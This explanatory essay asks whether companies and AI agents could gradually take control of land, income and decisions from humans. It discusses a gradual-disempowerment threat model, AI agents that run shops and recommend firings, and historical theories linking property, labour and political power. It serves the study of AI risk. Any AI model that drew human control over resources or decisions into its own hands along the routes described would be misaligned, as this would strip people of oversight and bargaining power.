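# Economic Systems and the Long-Run Distribution of Power Between Humans and Non-Human Economic Actors

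## What are non-human economic actors, and what counts as power over resources?

A non-human economic actor is anything other than a human being that produces, trades, owns property or makes decisions in an economy. Examples include companies, foundations, states and AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and can act in the world, for example by writing software or by buying and selling. Many historians and economists have argued that power ends up with those who own the means of production, or with those whose labour production depends on. By that argument, people could lose control over resources if companies and AI agents came to perform most economic activity. Control over resources here means the practical ability to decide how land, machines, energy and money are used, whoever holds the legal title.

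Ordinary talk about who "has" a resource runs several things together, and a single building is enough to pull them apart.

### Four things in one warehouse

Amazon rents a 143,000-square-foot delivery station in Dunstable, a town north-west of London, on a 15-year lease. AIMCo (2021), which invests for 32 pension, endowment and government funds in the Canadian province of Alberta, announced that it had bought the building for some of those clients and that another firm, Oxenwood Real Estate, would manage it. Such arrangements are common. Ontario Teachers’, a Canadian pension plan, bought five fully leased logistics properties in Sweden and Denmark with a local operating partner. Aware Super, an Australian pension fund, took a stake of almost half in a large warehouse beside Long Beach Airport in California, according to CoStar News' *Australian pension fund enters US industrial sector with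 Los Angeles deal* (2025).

Amazon has built an AI agent named Project Eluna that uses past and live data from across a building to predict bottlenecks and recommend to human operators where to move staff. The company planned its pilot for a site in Tennessee, so adding it to the Dunstable warehouse is a modest thought experiment. Who "has" the warehouse in that case depends on which of four things "has" means.

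One is doing the work. The loaders and drivers do it, with whatever machines help them. Eluna does some of it too, because it works out where twenty people should stand, which a supervisor would otherwise do.

Receiving the income is a separate matter. The loaders get wages. The rent goes to the Albertan funds and, through any pension funds among them, to retired people who may not know they have a stake in Dunstable. Amazon keeps what remains of its customers' payments after costs. Economists divide national income into the labour share, which people receive for their work, and the capital share, which is the rest. Capital here means everything productive other than human labour, including machines, buildings, software and AI systems. It also includes land, which is named separately where the difference matters. An AI agent does work, as an employee does, but it counts as capital and receives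 no wage, so any value from Eluna's scheduling becomes part of Amazon's profits.

Title is ownership that a court would recognise. Only a legal person can hold it, meaning an entity, human or not, that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. In Dunstable, the Albertan side holds the title. Amazon has a lease, which is a lesser right, and the pensioners have a claim on a fund but no right to the building itself.

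The last of the four is deciding how the resource is used, which happens at several levels. For 15 years Amazon decides what happens on the warehouse floor. Within Amazon, an operator decides where the staff go this afternoon, perhaps by accepting Eluna's recommendation without checking it. The owners decide whether to sell the building and who rents it next. Their decisions are larger than the operator's but much rarer, so a person could make all the large decisions and still have little to do with how the building runs on a given day.

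### Companies, foundations, states and AI agents

Non-human economic actors differ in how they are connected to people. A company is a legal person with shareholders who own it and directors who run it. The company owns its assets, so someone with 1% of the shares does not own 1% of any vans it has. The company can pay its profits to shareholders as dividends or keep them and buy more assets.

A foundation has no shareholders. A founder sets aside property for a purpose, such as medical research or the upkeep of a museum, and a board administers it. People may benefit from the money or sit on the board, but nobody can sell the foundation or take its property for themselves.

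States also own, buy and sell. Unlike other owners, a state makes and enforces the rules under which everyone else holds property. It can tax owners and expropriate them, which means taking their property by force or by law without full payment.

AI agents have no legal personality so far, and whatever an agent buys belongs to the person or company that deployed it. The usual workaround is for a legal person to sign the contracts and let the agent run the business. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes how Andon Labs, a company that experiments with AI-run businesses, signed a lease for a café in Stockholm and then gave an agent named Mona a budget and full authority over operations.

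Two features separate AI agents from older kinds of economic actor. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of both, and argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without machines suddenly seizing power. The first feature is that AI agents can be copied. A human expert takes years to train and can't be duplicated, but an operator can replicate an AI system for the price of the computing power it runs on. A firm with one good scheduling agent can have a copy in every warehouse within a week.

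The other feature is that AI agents can take over the positions people hold inside companies, foundations and states. A company has always been non-human in law, but people have answered its phones, run its accounts and sat on its board. They brought their own interests and scruples to work, and they could refuse an instruction or resign. If AI agents filled those positions, the company would be the same legal person with much less human judgement inside it. Companies and AI agents should therefore not simply be added together as "the non-human share", because a company that people own and staff is non-human in a much weaker sense than one that agents run.

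### Formal and actual power

The gap between the owner of the Dunstable warehouse and the operator on its floor is an example of the gap between formal and actual power. Laws and constitutions assign formal power, while actual power comes from wealth, force, organisation or being needed. People who aren't named on the title deed can still have some actual power over a property, such as a tenant with better lawyers than the landlord, a crowd that blocks the gate, a union that can call out every loader in the region, or the one technician who understands the sorting machine.

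*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives a precise version of the same idea for organisations. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Ownership confers only formal authority. In the model, an owner employs a subordinate to investigate several possible projects, which all look alike until somebody investigates. The owner learns the projects' values with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed owner picks the project she likes best. An uninformed owner accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could be far worse. The subordinate therefore makes the effective choice with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

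Suppose the subordinate is informed in 90% of cases. If the owner is informed in 80% of cases, the subordinate's preference determines the outcome in 18%. If the owner grows busy and is informed in only 10%, that figure rises to 81%, even though she still has the right to overrule any proposal.

Whether the owner loses profit from this depends on how closely her aims match the subordinate's. Aghion and Tirole write her expected gain, before counting her own effort, as *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, where *B* is the profit from her favourite project and *α* is the fraction of *B* she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. For the busy owner, an *α* of 0.9 yields about 83% of the best possible profit, and an *α* of 0.2 yields about 26%. An owner can therefore lose most of her actual power but little of her profit if whoever now decides has aims close to hers.

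In the model, real authority moves downwards when, among other conditions, the owner is overloaded, decisions are urgent, or ownership is spread over many parties who each gain little from stepping in. A manager like AIMCo, which managed more than $150 billion for 32 funds in 2021, plausibly meets the overload and dispersed-ownership conditions even before AI agents are involved.

A dismissal at a San Francisco shop shows how hard it can be to tell formal authority from actual authority. An AI agent named Luna manages Andon Market, another Andon Labs experiment, and in August 2026 an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts lost their job. Luna made the decision, according to KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026). But Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that the agent issued repeated warnings and then recommended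 dismissal, and that humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. By that account, humans kept formal authority. Whether they also kept actual authority depends on whether the reviewers knew enough to reject a bad recommendation and would have done so, which neither account establishes. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the agent had lost track of a policy it had written and needed a reminder, which suggests real human involvement.

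### Wealth and share of wealth

"People will be richer" and "people will own less of the world" can both be true. Take an economy with 100 units of wealth that grows to 1,000:

Today, people own 90 of 100 units, a share of 90%.
Later, people own 180 of 1,000 units, a share of 18%.

Their wealth has doubled, but their share of total wealth has fallen to a fifth of what it was. Which number matters depends on what they want to do with the wealth. People are better off if they want things that the economy can make more of, such as food or clothing, because 180 units buy more of these than 90 did. For things in fixed supply, such as land, their share matters more. If the price of land rises tenfold along with total wealth, 180 units buy only a fifth of the land that 90 units bought before. People who already own land are in a better position, as long as they do not sell it.

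Kulveit and colleagues use this difference to distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs. The first could lead to the second if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. But a group's share of wealth is not the same as its share of power, because a group with 18% of the wealth might hold all the votes or own the only port.

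### The links between work and control

The question is whether non-human actors that do a growing share of the work will also come to receive more of the income, hold title to more of the resources and make more of the decisions, and if so, through which steps.

The steps need to be stated separately because a story about gradual loss of control can sound convincing as a whole even when one of its steps fails. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such stories that focuses on their mechanisms, finds that accounts of this type commonly assume AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. Someone who doubts the conclusion should be able to say which of the six steps fails.

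1. From people to machines in the work itself. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this, since firms that insist on close human oversight would fall behind firms that do not. Businesses expect movement too: over half of organisations think that by 2028 AI will autonomously make or execute more than a quarter of their operational warehouse decisions, as Peachey (2026), in *AI could make a quarter of warehouse decisions autonomously by 2028*, reports. That is a forecast by the firms themselves, and "make or execute" covers both choosing and merely carrying out. Individual projects also stall. Amazon tested a multi-armed robot, Blue Jay, that could handle about three-quarters of the types of item it stores, and had stopped using it by February 2026.

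2. From work to income. When an AI agent replaces a worker, the money that went out as a wage goes to the owner of the agent, to the agent's supplier or to customers through lower prices. The link weakens if the tasks left to people become valuable enough to hold wages up. Even if it holds, a falling labour share is not the same as a falling human share of income, because people may own the machines.

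3. From income to title. Whoever receives income and saves it acquires property. Non-human actors would gain ground here if companies and foundations kept their earnings and bought assets with them, or if the law allowed AI agents to own things. The link fails to the extent that every company has human shareholders who can claim what it accumulates.

4. From title to decision. An owner has the right to decide, and the busy owner in Aghion and Tirole's model shows how little that right may amount to. States can overrule owners as well. A weak link here would cut both ways: property in non-human hands would be less of a threat, and property in human hands would be less of a protection.

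5. From work straight to decision. Hiring staff, choosing suppliers and planning investments are all work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to give more of it to AI systems. When that happens the decision moves although the title stays where it was. The link fails if people keep the knowledge and the time to overrule what the agents propose.

6. From work to bargaining power. People whose labour others need can withhold it, and this gives them a hold over employers and governments that no deed records. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve human interests largely because they depend on human participation, and that a state which lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to keep its citizens represented. Those who gained actual power in this way could then rewrite the formal rules, including the ones that protect property. The link fails if votes,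 courts or habits of restraint go on working after the need for labour has gone.

Four of the six (work, income, title and decision) form one route. The other two, delegated decisions and lost bargaining power, are shortcuts around its middle, so a single break would not stop everything. A law that kept all title with human beings would close the route through property but leave both shortcuts open. Guaranteed human review of every large decision would close the shortcuts but leave the property route open, and the reviewers might end up overseeing assets that humans no longer owned.

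## Does the distribution of property decide who rules?

Political theorists have long studied two of those links, the one from legal ownership to control over decisions and the one from being needed to bargaining power. The main theories differ on whether a group's power comes from owning resources, being needed by others, or being able to use force.

### Aristotle and Harrington on land

In the *Politics*, from the fourth century BC, Aristotle sorted constitutions by whether one person, a few or many rule. He then argued that the numbers are incidental, since oligarchy is rule by the rich and democracy is rule by the poor, and the rich merely happen to be few almost everywhere. A constitution could therefore change because a class had grown, shrunk or become richer, even if nobody intended a reform. Tarentum, a Greek city in southern Italy, became a democracy after many of its leading men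 died in a battle.

The English theorist James Harrington, in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), turned this idea into something close to a measurable rule. Oceana is England under an invented name, and he was writing seven years after the execution of Charles I. He held that the form of government follows the "balance" of property in land:

- If one man owns about three quarters of the land, the government is an absolute monarchy. The Ottoman sultan was his example.
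- If a nobility, perhaps together with the clergy, owns that much, the government is a "mixed monarchy", in which a king has to rule with the nobles, as in Spain and Poland. A shorter list that circulates as *From “Oceana”* has "aristocracy, or mixed monarchy" here.
- If the people hold the land so widely that neither one man nor a few outweigh them, the government is a commonwealth.

James Harrington argued that land gives its owner power because people need food: "he who wants bread is his servant that will feed him". Someone who feeds a whole people therefore has power over them. He thought money mattered less because it moves too easily to give anyone secure power, but he made an exception for trading states with little land, such as Holland and Genoa.

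Harrington thought force could sustain, for a time, a government that did not match the distribution of land. He called such a government tyranny, oligarchy or anarchy, depending on whether one man, a few or the people held power, and he expected none of them to last. Either the rulers would redistribute the land by force to fit the government, or the landowners would change the government to reflect who owned the land.

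Thomas Hobbes had argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that agreements bind nobody without a sword to enforce them. Harrington replied that the sword requires an army, and that soldiers end up obeying whoever owns the land that feeds them, so a ruler with no land could not rely on his army. He also thought that taxes could not take the place of land, because a ruler who pays his troops by taxing other people's estates makes the owners hate him but leaves them with the land.

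Harrington used the theory to explain the English Civil War. By his count, about 250 lords and churchmen in the medieval kingdom held 60,000 knights' fees, estates that each owed the king one soldier. Henry VII feared these lords and had laws passed that weakened them. One law protected farmhouses with twenty acres or more, which created independent farmers who no longer had to fight for a lord. Another stopped nobles from keeping armed followers, and a third made it easier for them to sell their estates. Henry VIII then dissolved the monasteries, and much of their land passed to commoners. By the 1640s the king had neither a strong nobility nor an army of his own, so Harrington concluded that the collapse of the old government had caused the war, not the other way round.

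Harrington had challenged royalists to explain how a monarchy could stand on land that the people owned, but in 1660 the monarchy came back without the old lords recovering their share of the land. A defender of the theory could answer that the restored kings had to work with Parliament, and that James II lost his throne in 1688 after trying to rule without it. But Harrington never said how long a mismatch between property and government could last, and if it can last several decades, almost any government fits the theory. His prediction about taxes fared worse, since Britain went on to pay for a large army and navy out of taxation for centuries, although landowners dominated the Parliament that voted the money.

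His own history also contains a difficulty, because in both England and Rome political power came first and the new distribution of property followed. Land in England changed hands because two kings passed laws and seized monasteries. In Rome, by his account, the general Sulla took land from citizens and gave it to 47 legions of his soldiers.

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, pointed out in an essay reprinted in the course reader *Week 4* that the commoners of Great Britain together owned far more than the crown, yet the crown could still withstand them. Hume thought this would change if members of the House of Commons had to obey instructions from their constituents, because the commoners' property would then have its full political influence. A group can own most of a country and still have little say in running it if it has no way to act together.

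### Marx and Cohen on production

Harrington described what a shift in property would do, but he had no general account of why property shifts. Karl Marx supplied one in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). In Marx's account, society rests on its productive forces, meaning tools, raw materials, skills and labour. Each stage of their development goes with certain relations of production, which determine who controls these forces and who works for whom. Law and politics, he argued, form a "superstructure" that rests on these relations.

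For a while, the relations of production help output grow, but later they hold it back and become, in Marx's word, its "fetters". Guild rules that capped the number of workers in a workshop did little harm when everyone used hand tools, but they obstructed anyone who wanted to open a factory. Marx wrote that an era of social revolution then begins, and law and politics change along with the economic foundation.

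Marx's argument looks circular because he held both that technology explains the economic structure and that capitalism, an economic structure, drives technology forward. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to remove the circle with functional explanation, which explains a thing by its effects. For example, birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. On Cohen's reading, capitalism likewise exists at its stage of history because it develops technology. An economic structure lasts only as long as it helps production grow.

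Cohen also changed what counts as property. If law is part of the superstructure, legal ownership can't belong to the foundation that is supposed to explain it. He therefore defined relations of production as relations of effective power over productive forces, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* (2022) explains. A landlord who has the deeds but can't collect rent or evict anyone would not control the land in this sense.

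Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, objected that Cohen had left out the mechanism. Nobody chooses an economic structure for the sake of human productive power in general, so Cohen needed to explain what removes the structures that fail. Biologists can explain birds' hollow bones by pointing out that birds with worse bones left fewer offspring. Elster wanted a comparable account of how individual people's choices add up to the result, and he did not think Cohen had explained anything without one.

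Cohen replied that an explanation can be a good one before anyone knows its details. Darwin's followers were right about why birds have hollow bones decades before they understood genetics. The reply is fair, but it needs strong evidence that the pattern exists, and the entry on Marx in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the historical record "patchy at best". Critics cite as counterexamples long periods of Chinese history, and Poland, where landlords imposed a "second serfdom" on the peasants. A ruling class may accept a poorer country in order to keep control of it.

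Competition is an obvious candidate for the missing mechanism. People try out different arrangements, and the productive ones spread because those who use them outsell or outfight their rivals. But this process depends on accident and on how much competition there is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so it can't support Marx's confidence about where history was heading. It would also work slowly, or not at all, in a country that was safe from rivals.

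### Why governments need investors

Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, described a mechanism that works within a few months and does not require owners to hold office, bribe anyone or even agree with one another. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, summarises the argument of his 1982 article. It runs roughly as follows:

1. In a market economy, private owners decide whether to build factories and hire people.
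2. A government cannot order them to do so. It has to make it worth their while.
3. When a government proposes something that would lower profits, owners invest less or take their money elsewhere, each for ordinary business reasons.
4. Unemployment rises and the economy slows.
5. Voters blame the government.
6. Politicians know all this in advance, so they never make many of the proposals in the first place.

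Farrelly gives the example of a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. No one would have to lobby against it, because the lost jobs would be punishment enough for the government. Lindblom thought the market discourages reform in this way but doesn't prevent it. He concluded that no country with a market could be fully democratic, even though democracies had arisen only in countries with markets.

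Owners have the power Lindblom described because others need their investment. A factory owner who can refuse to invest is in much the same position as a workforce that can refuse to work. Ownership matters because it gives the owner the right to refuse, and it would matter much less if a government could easily replace the owner's investment with its own.

The strongest form of the claim is that no government can escape the constraint, whichever party wins the election. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, tested this logic with a mathematical model and found that it fails if the government taxes the profits that owners spend on consumption but not the profits they reinvest. Under such a tax, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment.

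For example, an owner has 100 in profit and can earn 10% by investing it for a year. The government wants to take 40%.

| | Spend now | Invest, then spend next year | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% tax on all profit | 60 | 63.6 | 6% |
| 40% tax on profit taken out to spend | 60 | 66 | 10% |
| The same tax, announced now but starting next year | 100 | 66 | −34% |

Under the ordinary tax in the first row, the owner has 60 left to invest and pays tax again on what it earns, so her return on waiting falls from 10% to 6%. In the second row, she invests the full 100 and pays 40% of whatever she takes out. Because the rate is the same whether she spends now or later, the tax doesn't reduce her incentive to invest.

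In the third row the constraint returns, because if she expects the tax but does not yet have to pay it, she does best to take her money out at once. Przeworski and Wallerstein found more generally that policies that do no harm to investment once they are in force reduce it while people are waiting for them. That is a serious problem for a democracy, where parties announce their plans before elections and legislatures debate them for months. A government that survived the transition could redistribute a great deal, but many would back down before then.

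This result has two limits. First, the arithmetic assumes that the owner can't avoid the tax by moving abroad, but Farrelly stresses that real industries often can. Second, the tax redistributes only consumption. Workers could end up with most of the goods and live comfortably without controlling the country's resources, because owners would still decide which factories to build, where to build them and what they should make.

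### Force, belief and organisation

The theories so far all start from the economy. Max Weber, the German sociologist, doubted that the economy always comes first. In *Economy and Society* (1922) he defined power as the chance of getting one's way even against resistance, and he treated wealth as one of several bases for it. People also act together as status groups, which share a claim to social honour, and as parties, which exist to win power. Wealth can be a result of power as well as its cause, as when a conqueror hands out estates.

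Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) bears on Harrington's argument about armies. A feudal knight owned his horse and armour, so a king who wanted to fight needed his cooperation. Modern soldiers do not own their weapons, and officials do not own their offices or files, because rulers gradually took the tools of war and administration away from the people who used them. Rulers could then replace anyone who disobeyed. On this view, who rules depends on who controls the means of coercion, and those people may not be the ones who own the farms.

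In the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four sources of power, each with its own kind of organisation. Ideological power comes from shared meaning and ritual, economic power from production and exchange, military power from organised violence, and political power from the central administration of a territory. He separated military from political power because many historical states did not control all the armed men on their own land. Churches, armies, markets and states each reach different people over different distances, so none can fully absorb the others, and the dominant one changes from one period to the next.

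Mann also explained how a state could have interests of its own. A state governs a whole territory from the centre, which no class or company does, and other groups need this done. An essay from the American Social Science Research Council makes the related complaint that many US social scientists had treated government as merely the arena where classes and interest groups fight.

This theory fits the awkward cases better than Harrington's or Marx's does. It can accommodate a general like Sulla, a tax-funded navy, or a landless ruling army such as the Mamluks of Egypt. But it is less precise, because any of four sources of power may turn out to be decisive. It can therefore describe nearly every outcome after the event but predict few of them.

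### Politics that shapes the economy

*Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (2005), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, describes how wealth and political power shape each other. In this framework, political institutions determine who has formal power, while the distribution of wealth and the ability to organise or fight determine who has actual power. Formal and actual power together determine the economic rules, such as who may own land or enter a trade. Those rules affect how fast the economy grows and who gets the proceeds, and so determine the later distribution of wealth. People who have power can also rewrite the political institutions to keep some of it.

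Rewriting institutions matters because promises are hard to enforce. A king who needs money may promise merchants secure property, but once he has the money he has reason to break his promise. The merchants will therefore want a parliament that can make him keep it. Acemoglu and Robinson built their model of democratisation around the same problem, with the poor in the place of the merchants.

*The Rise of Europe* (2005) applies this reasoning to Atlantic trade. After 1500, several countries had the same opportunity to grow rich from trade with the Americas and Asia. In England and the Netherlands, where rulers were already relatively weak, much of the profit went to merchants outside the royal circle, who used it to demand tighter limits on the crown. In Spain and Portugal, the crown controlled the trade and kept more of the proceeds, which strengthened it. On this account, property alone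 did not decide who ruled, because older institutions affected who gained from the trade. But new wealth did change English politics, much as Harrington would have expected.

States also have to be built before they can enforce property rights. In *The Origins of State Capacity*, Besley and Persson (2009) model the ability to tax and uphold contracts as something governments invest in. They find that external wars, political stability and inclusive institutions all encourage this investment, and cross-country correlations are consistent with their findings. According to The New York Review of Books, Lindblom's earlier book, *Politics and Markets*, likewise holds that markets exist only under the protection of political authority. Owners can put pressure on a government by withholding investment, but they depend on that government to recognise their ownership.

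### Where the predictions differ

| Theory | Main source of power | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harrington | Owning most of the land | Governments that last for generations with little land behind them |
| Marx and Cohen | Control of production, in whatever form helps it grow | Wasteful economic structures that survive for centuries |
| Lindblom | Being needed as an investor | Governments that cut profits sharply and keep their investment |
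| Weber and Mann | Several sources, including force and belief | One source that reliably explains all the others |
| Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson | Wealth and force, together with inherited institutions | The same economic change having the same political effect everywhere |

The differences are sharpest for a group that owns a great deal but does no work that others need and commands no soldiers.

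Harrington's reasons for his rule suggest that such a group would not rule, although the rule itself seems to put it in charge. Land gave its owners power because it fed people who would otherwise starve and supported the men who fought for them. An owner with neither dependants nor soldiers would have property without that power. Cohen's version of Marx implies that the group keeps control only while its control helps production to grow. For Lindblom, the group's power depends on whether its members still decide where money goes and could do damage by withholding it. Shareholders who leave every such decision to managers may already have given that power away.

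Weber and Mann would look first at who commands the armed forces and the administration, since those people could expropriate the group whenever they chose. On Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson's account, laws and constitutions written in the group's favour could protect it long after its actual power had gone. But the group could do little to defend those laws if somebody with more actual power wanted to change them.

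## Did the need for their labour and service win ordinary people power?

For most of history most people owned very little, so any power they had came from something other than property. A common account is that rulers and employers granted them rights because they needed them, first in the fields and later in factories and armies. The Black Death is a natural test of this account because it made workers scarce within a couple of years without changing who owned the land.

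### Serfdom after the Black Death

The plague reached England in 1348 and killed between a third and a half of the population. Landowners suddenly had more land than people to work it. Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, but employers broke the law to get workers. A century later, a labourer's wage bought roughly twice as much as before the plague. Many English peasants were serfs, who owed their lord labour or dues and could not leave his estate without permission. After the plague, serfs left for vacant farms or towns, and lords who wanted to keep them had to offer better terms. By 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared from England.

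Lords east of the Elbe, in Prussia, Poland and Bohemia, also lost peasants, but over the following centuries they tightened their hold on those who remained. Russian peasants could still leave their landlords in 1550, but a hundred years later they were serfs.

In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), the economist Evsey Domar explained how a shortage of workers can lead to bondage. Suppose that good land is free to anyone who will farm it, and that a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on its own plot. A landlord who wants the family as tenants gets no rent, because they will leave to farm for themselves unless he lets them keep all 100 sacks. If the government forbids them to leave, he can take 50 sacks and let them live on the other 50. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but never all three. The American North had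 free land and free farmers, but no large class of landlords. Russia had plenty of land and a government that wanted landlords, so the peasants lost their freedom.

Russia was at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden for 50 of the 103 years up to 1595. The government could not pay its soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them estates. Then Russia's conquests along the Volga opened up better soil, and peasants moved there in large numbers. The great magnates were happy for peasants to move because they could attract workers with privileges and protection, but the soldiers with small estates pressed the government to stop the movement. In this case, the state's need for military service won the soldiers power over the peasants.

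Domar admitted that England does not fit his theory, because English lords had the same motive to bind peasants after the plague and serfdom still did not come back. He gave a political explanation. The plague probably hit some estates harder than others, so lords who had lost many peasants wanted free movement, at least for a while, and lords who had lost few opposed it. Because the lords were divided, they could not get the government to act for them.

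In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner went further and rejected all explanations based on the ratio of land to labour. Population had fallen in both eastern and western Europe, he reasoned, but serfdom had moved in opposite directions, as Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) recounts. He attributed the difference to the balance of strength between lords and peasants, whose villages were better organised in the west.

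*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) showed how the same shortage could have both effects. In its model, an employer can spend money on "guns", meaning anything that helps him harm workers who refuse him, such as guards or a friendly court. A worker who refuses gets what he could earn elsewhere, minus this harm. A peasant who could make 60 in a town, but expects 25 worth of punishment for leaving, will accept any terms worth more than 35.

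Scarce labour can increase or reduce coercion. Grain becomes more expensive, so the employer gains more from each hour of work and has more reason to pay for coercion. But towns and rival farms also offer more, which makes the peasant harder to hold. Acemoglu and Wolitzky proved that, in their model, scarcity increases coercion if and only if its direct effect on the price of output is larger than its direct effect on what workers could get elsewhere.

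They think the price of grain probably mattered more in eastern Europe, where a runaway serf had fewer towns to go to. This may answer Brenner, though he could reply that peasants had nowhere to go partly because the lords were so strong. Either way, being needed helped peasants only where they could go and work for somebody else.

Domar also argued that if population grows until a free labourer earns only enough to stay alive, a slave costs about as much as a hired man and is more trouble. Owning people then becomes pointless, and the slaves "become free provided they stay poor". By the same logic, an owner who needs no workers has no reason to force people to work or to offer them anything.

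### Democracy as a concession

Freedom to leave an estate gives people much less power than a share in government. In two papers from 2000 and 2001, Acemoglu and Robinson set out a theory of how the poor got the vote. They argued that an elite shares power with people whose aims it opposes when it fears a revolution and cannot buy them off in any other way.

In an economy with an income of 100 a year, the elite might get 60 and the poor majority 40. A revolution would let the poor take everything, but the fighting would destroy a share *m* of it. The poor would be left with 100 × (1 − *m*), which is more than 40 whenever *m* is below 60%. More generally, the poor gain from a revolution if *m* is smaller than the elite's share of income.

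Suppose *m* is 50%, so that revolution would give the poor 50 a year. The elite can beat this by handing over 15 a year, which brings the poor up to 55. But this promise is as hard to enforce as a king's promise to his merchants, because crowds soon go home and the elite then has no reason to keep paying. Over ten years the options look like this:

| | The poor get | The elite gets |
|---|---|---|
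| Nothing changes | 400 | 600 |
| Revolution | 500 | 0 |
| The elite pays for one year, then stops | 415 | 585 |
| The poor get the vote and keep the payments going | 550 | 450 |

The poor will turn down a promise that they expect to last only a year, because revolution would give them more. The vote lets them enforce the promise, and the elite would rather grant it and keep 450 than lose everything. Democracy costs the elite 15 a year in this example, so they would use force instead if it worked and cost less.

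In this model, automation could make revolution more or less likely. Suppose machines raise the elite's share of income from 60% to 90%. The poor then have only 10 a year to lose, instead of 40, so a successful revolution would leave them better off even if it destroyed most of the economy. Better repression makes revolt less attractive by lowering its chance of success. Suppose a failed revolt leaves the poor with nothing and a successful one still gives them 50. They would need an 80% chance of success to justify revolting when they have 40 a year, but only 20% when they have 10. Automated surveillance and policing might push the chance below 20%, and nothing in the model determines whether they would.

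The calculation also leaves out whether anyone needs the poor as workers. In this theory, the poor win concessions because they could take things by force. Work matters indirectly, for example because factories bring people together in cities, where they can organise. Anyone who uses this theory to predict that full automation would end democracy therefore has to show that machines would remove the threat of revolt, not only the need for labour.

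### Riots and the Reform Act of 1832

The Great Reform Act of 1832 moved parliamentary seats from half-empty English boroughs to the growing industrial cities and gave the vote to more men of property. The Whig prime minister, Earl Grey, told the House of Lords that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm labourers across the English countryside had smashed threshing machines, among other things, in the Swing riots.

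Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether those riots helped reform to pass. They studied the general election of 1831, which was in effect a referendum on the bill. The Whigs and the few Radicals supported it, and most Tories opposed it. For each of 244 English constituencies, Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 recorded riots took place within 10 kilometres and compared this with the share of seats that reformers won, allowing for earlier results in the same place. Each extra riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share. That share was 5.2 points higher in the quarter of constituencies with the most riots (at least 12 each) than in the quarter with the fewest (at most one).

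Riots might have broken out in places that were already turning to the Whigs. Aidt and Franck therefore used a constituency's travel time from the first riots to predict how many riots it had, since the unrest spread along the roads from Kent. The estimated effect was larger with this method. Nearby riots also did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. These results are good evidence that first-hand experience of violence changed votes.

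The labourers got nothing from the 1832 Reform Act. It roughly doubled the electorate, from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but the new voters were people such as householders with property worth £10 a year. The Whigs had wanted to enfranchise the "respectable" classes long before the riots, and they put the riots down by force. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, an elite gives power to the people it fears, whereas in 1832 the elite gave some power to a neighbouring social group that might otherwise have joined the rioters.

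The evidence from Parliament is less favourable to the theory. In a later study, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck looked at the vote of 22 March 1831, when the bill survived by 302 votes to 301. Violence in towns had some influence on how members voted, but rural riots had none. Petitions and public meetings mattered more than fear of revolt, and the bill would probably have failed without them. Members were also more likely to support the bill if their county stood to gain seats. These findings are compatible with the earlier result, since most members did not live in the constituencies they represented and had not seen the riots that frightened their voters.

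In Africa, droughts set off riots, which raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points, according to *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), a column by the researchers on Naked Capitalism. One reason they give for the riots is that people whose income has fallen lose less by spending time on protest. If that is right, a fall in the value of people's work could make them more dangerous to a government, at least for a while.

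### Soldiers and voters

Governments have also needed ordinary people to fight. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. In years of war, the average army grew from about 95,000 soldiers in the seventeenth century to 2.8 million in the twentieth. The share of the population under arms stayed just under 2% for three centuries, then rose to 3.4% in the twentieth.

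Onorato and colleagues attribute mass armies mainly to railways. Earlier armies fed themselves from the land they marched through, which could not have fed millions of soldiers. The usual explanation is the French Revolution and its idea of a nation in arms, but the researchers found little sign of a jump after 1789. In their data, countries with more kilometres of railway mobilised more of their people, and countries that acquired cruise missiles mobilised fewer, although the researchers are less confident that the missiles were the cause. If military service did give ordinary men power over their governments, that power lasted for about a century and depended on the technology of the time.

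To help judge whether service brought the vote, the table compares the dates Onorato and colleagues give for universal conscription with the dates when nearly all men could vote. Universal conscription here means a draft that rich men could not buy their way out of.

| | Universal conscription | Vote for nearly all men |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1905 (and briefly in 1793–94) | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
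| Britain | 1916 | 1918 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |

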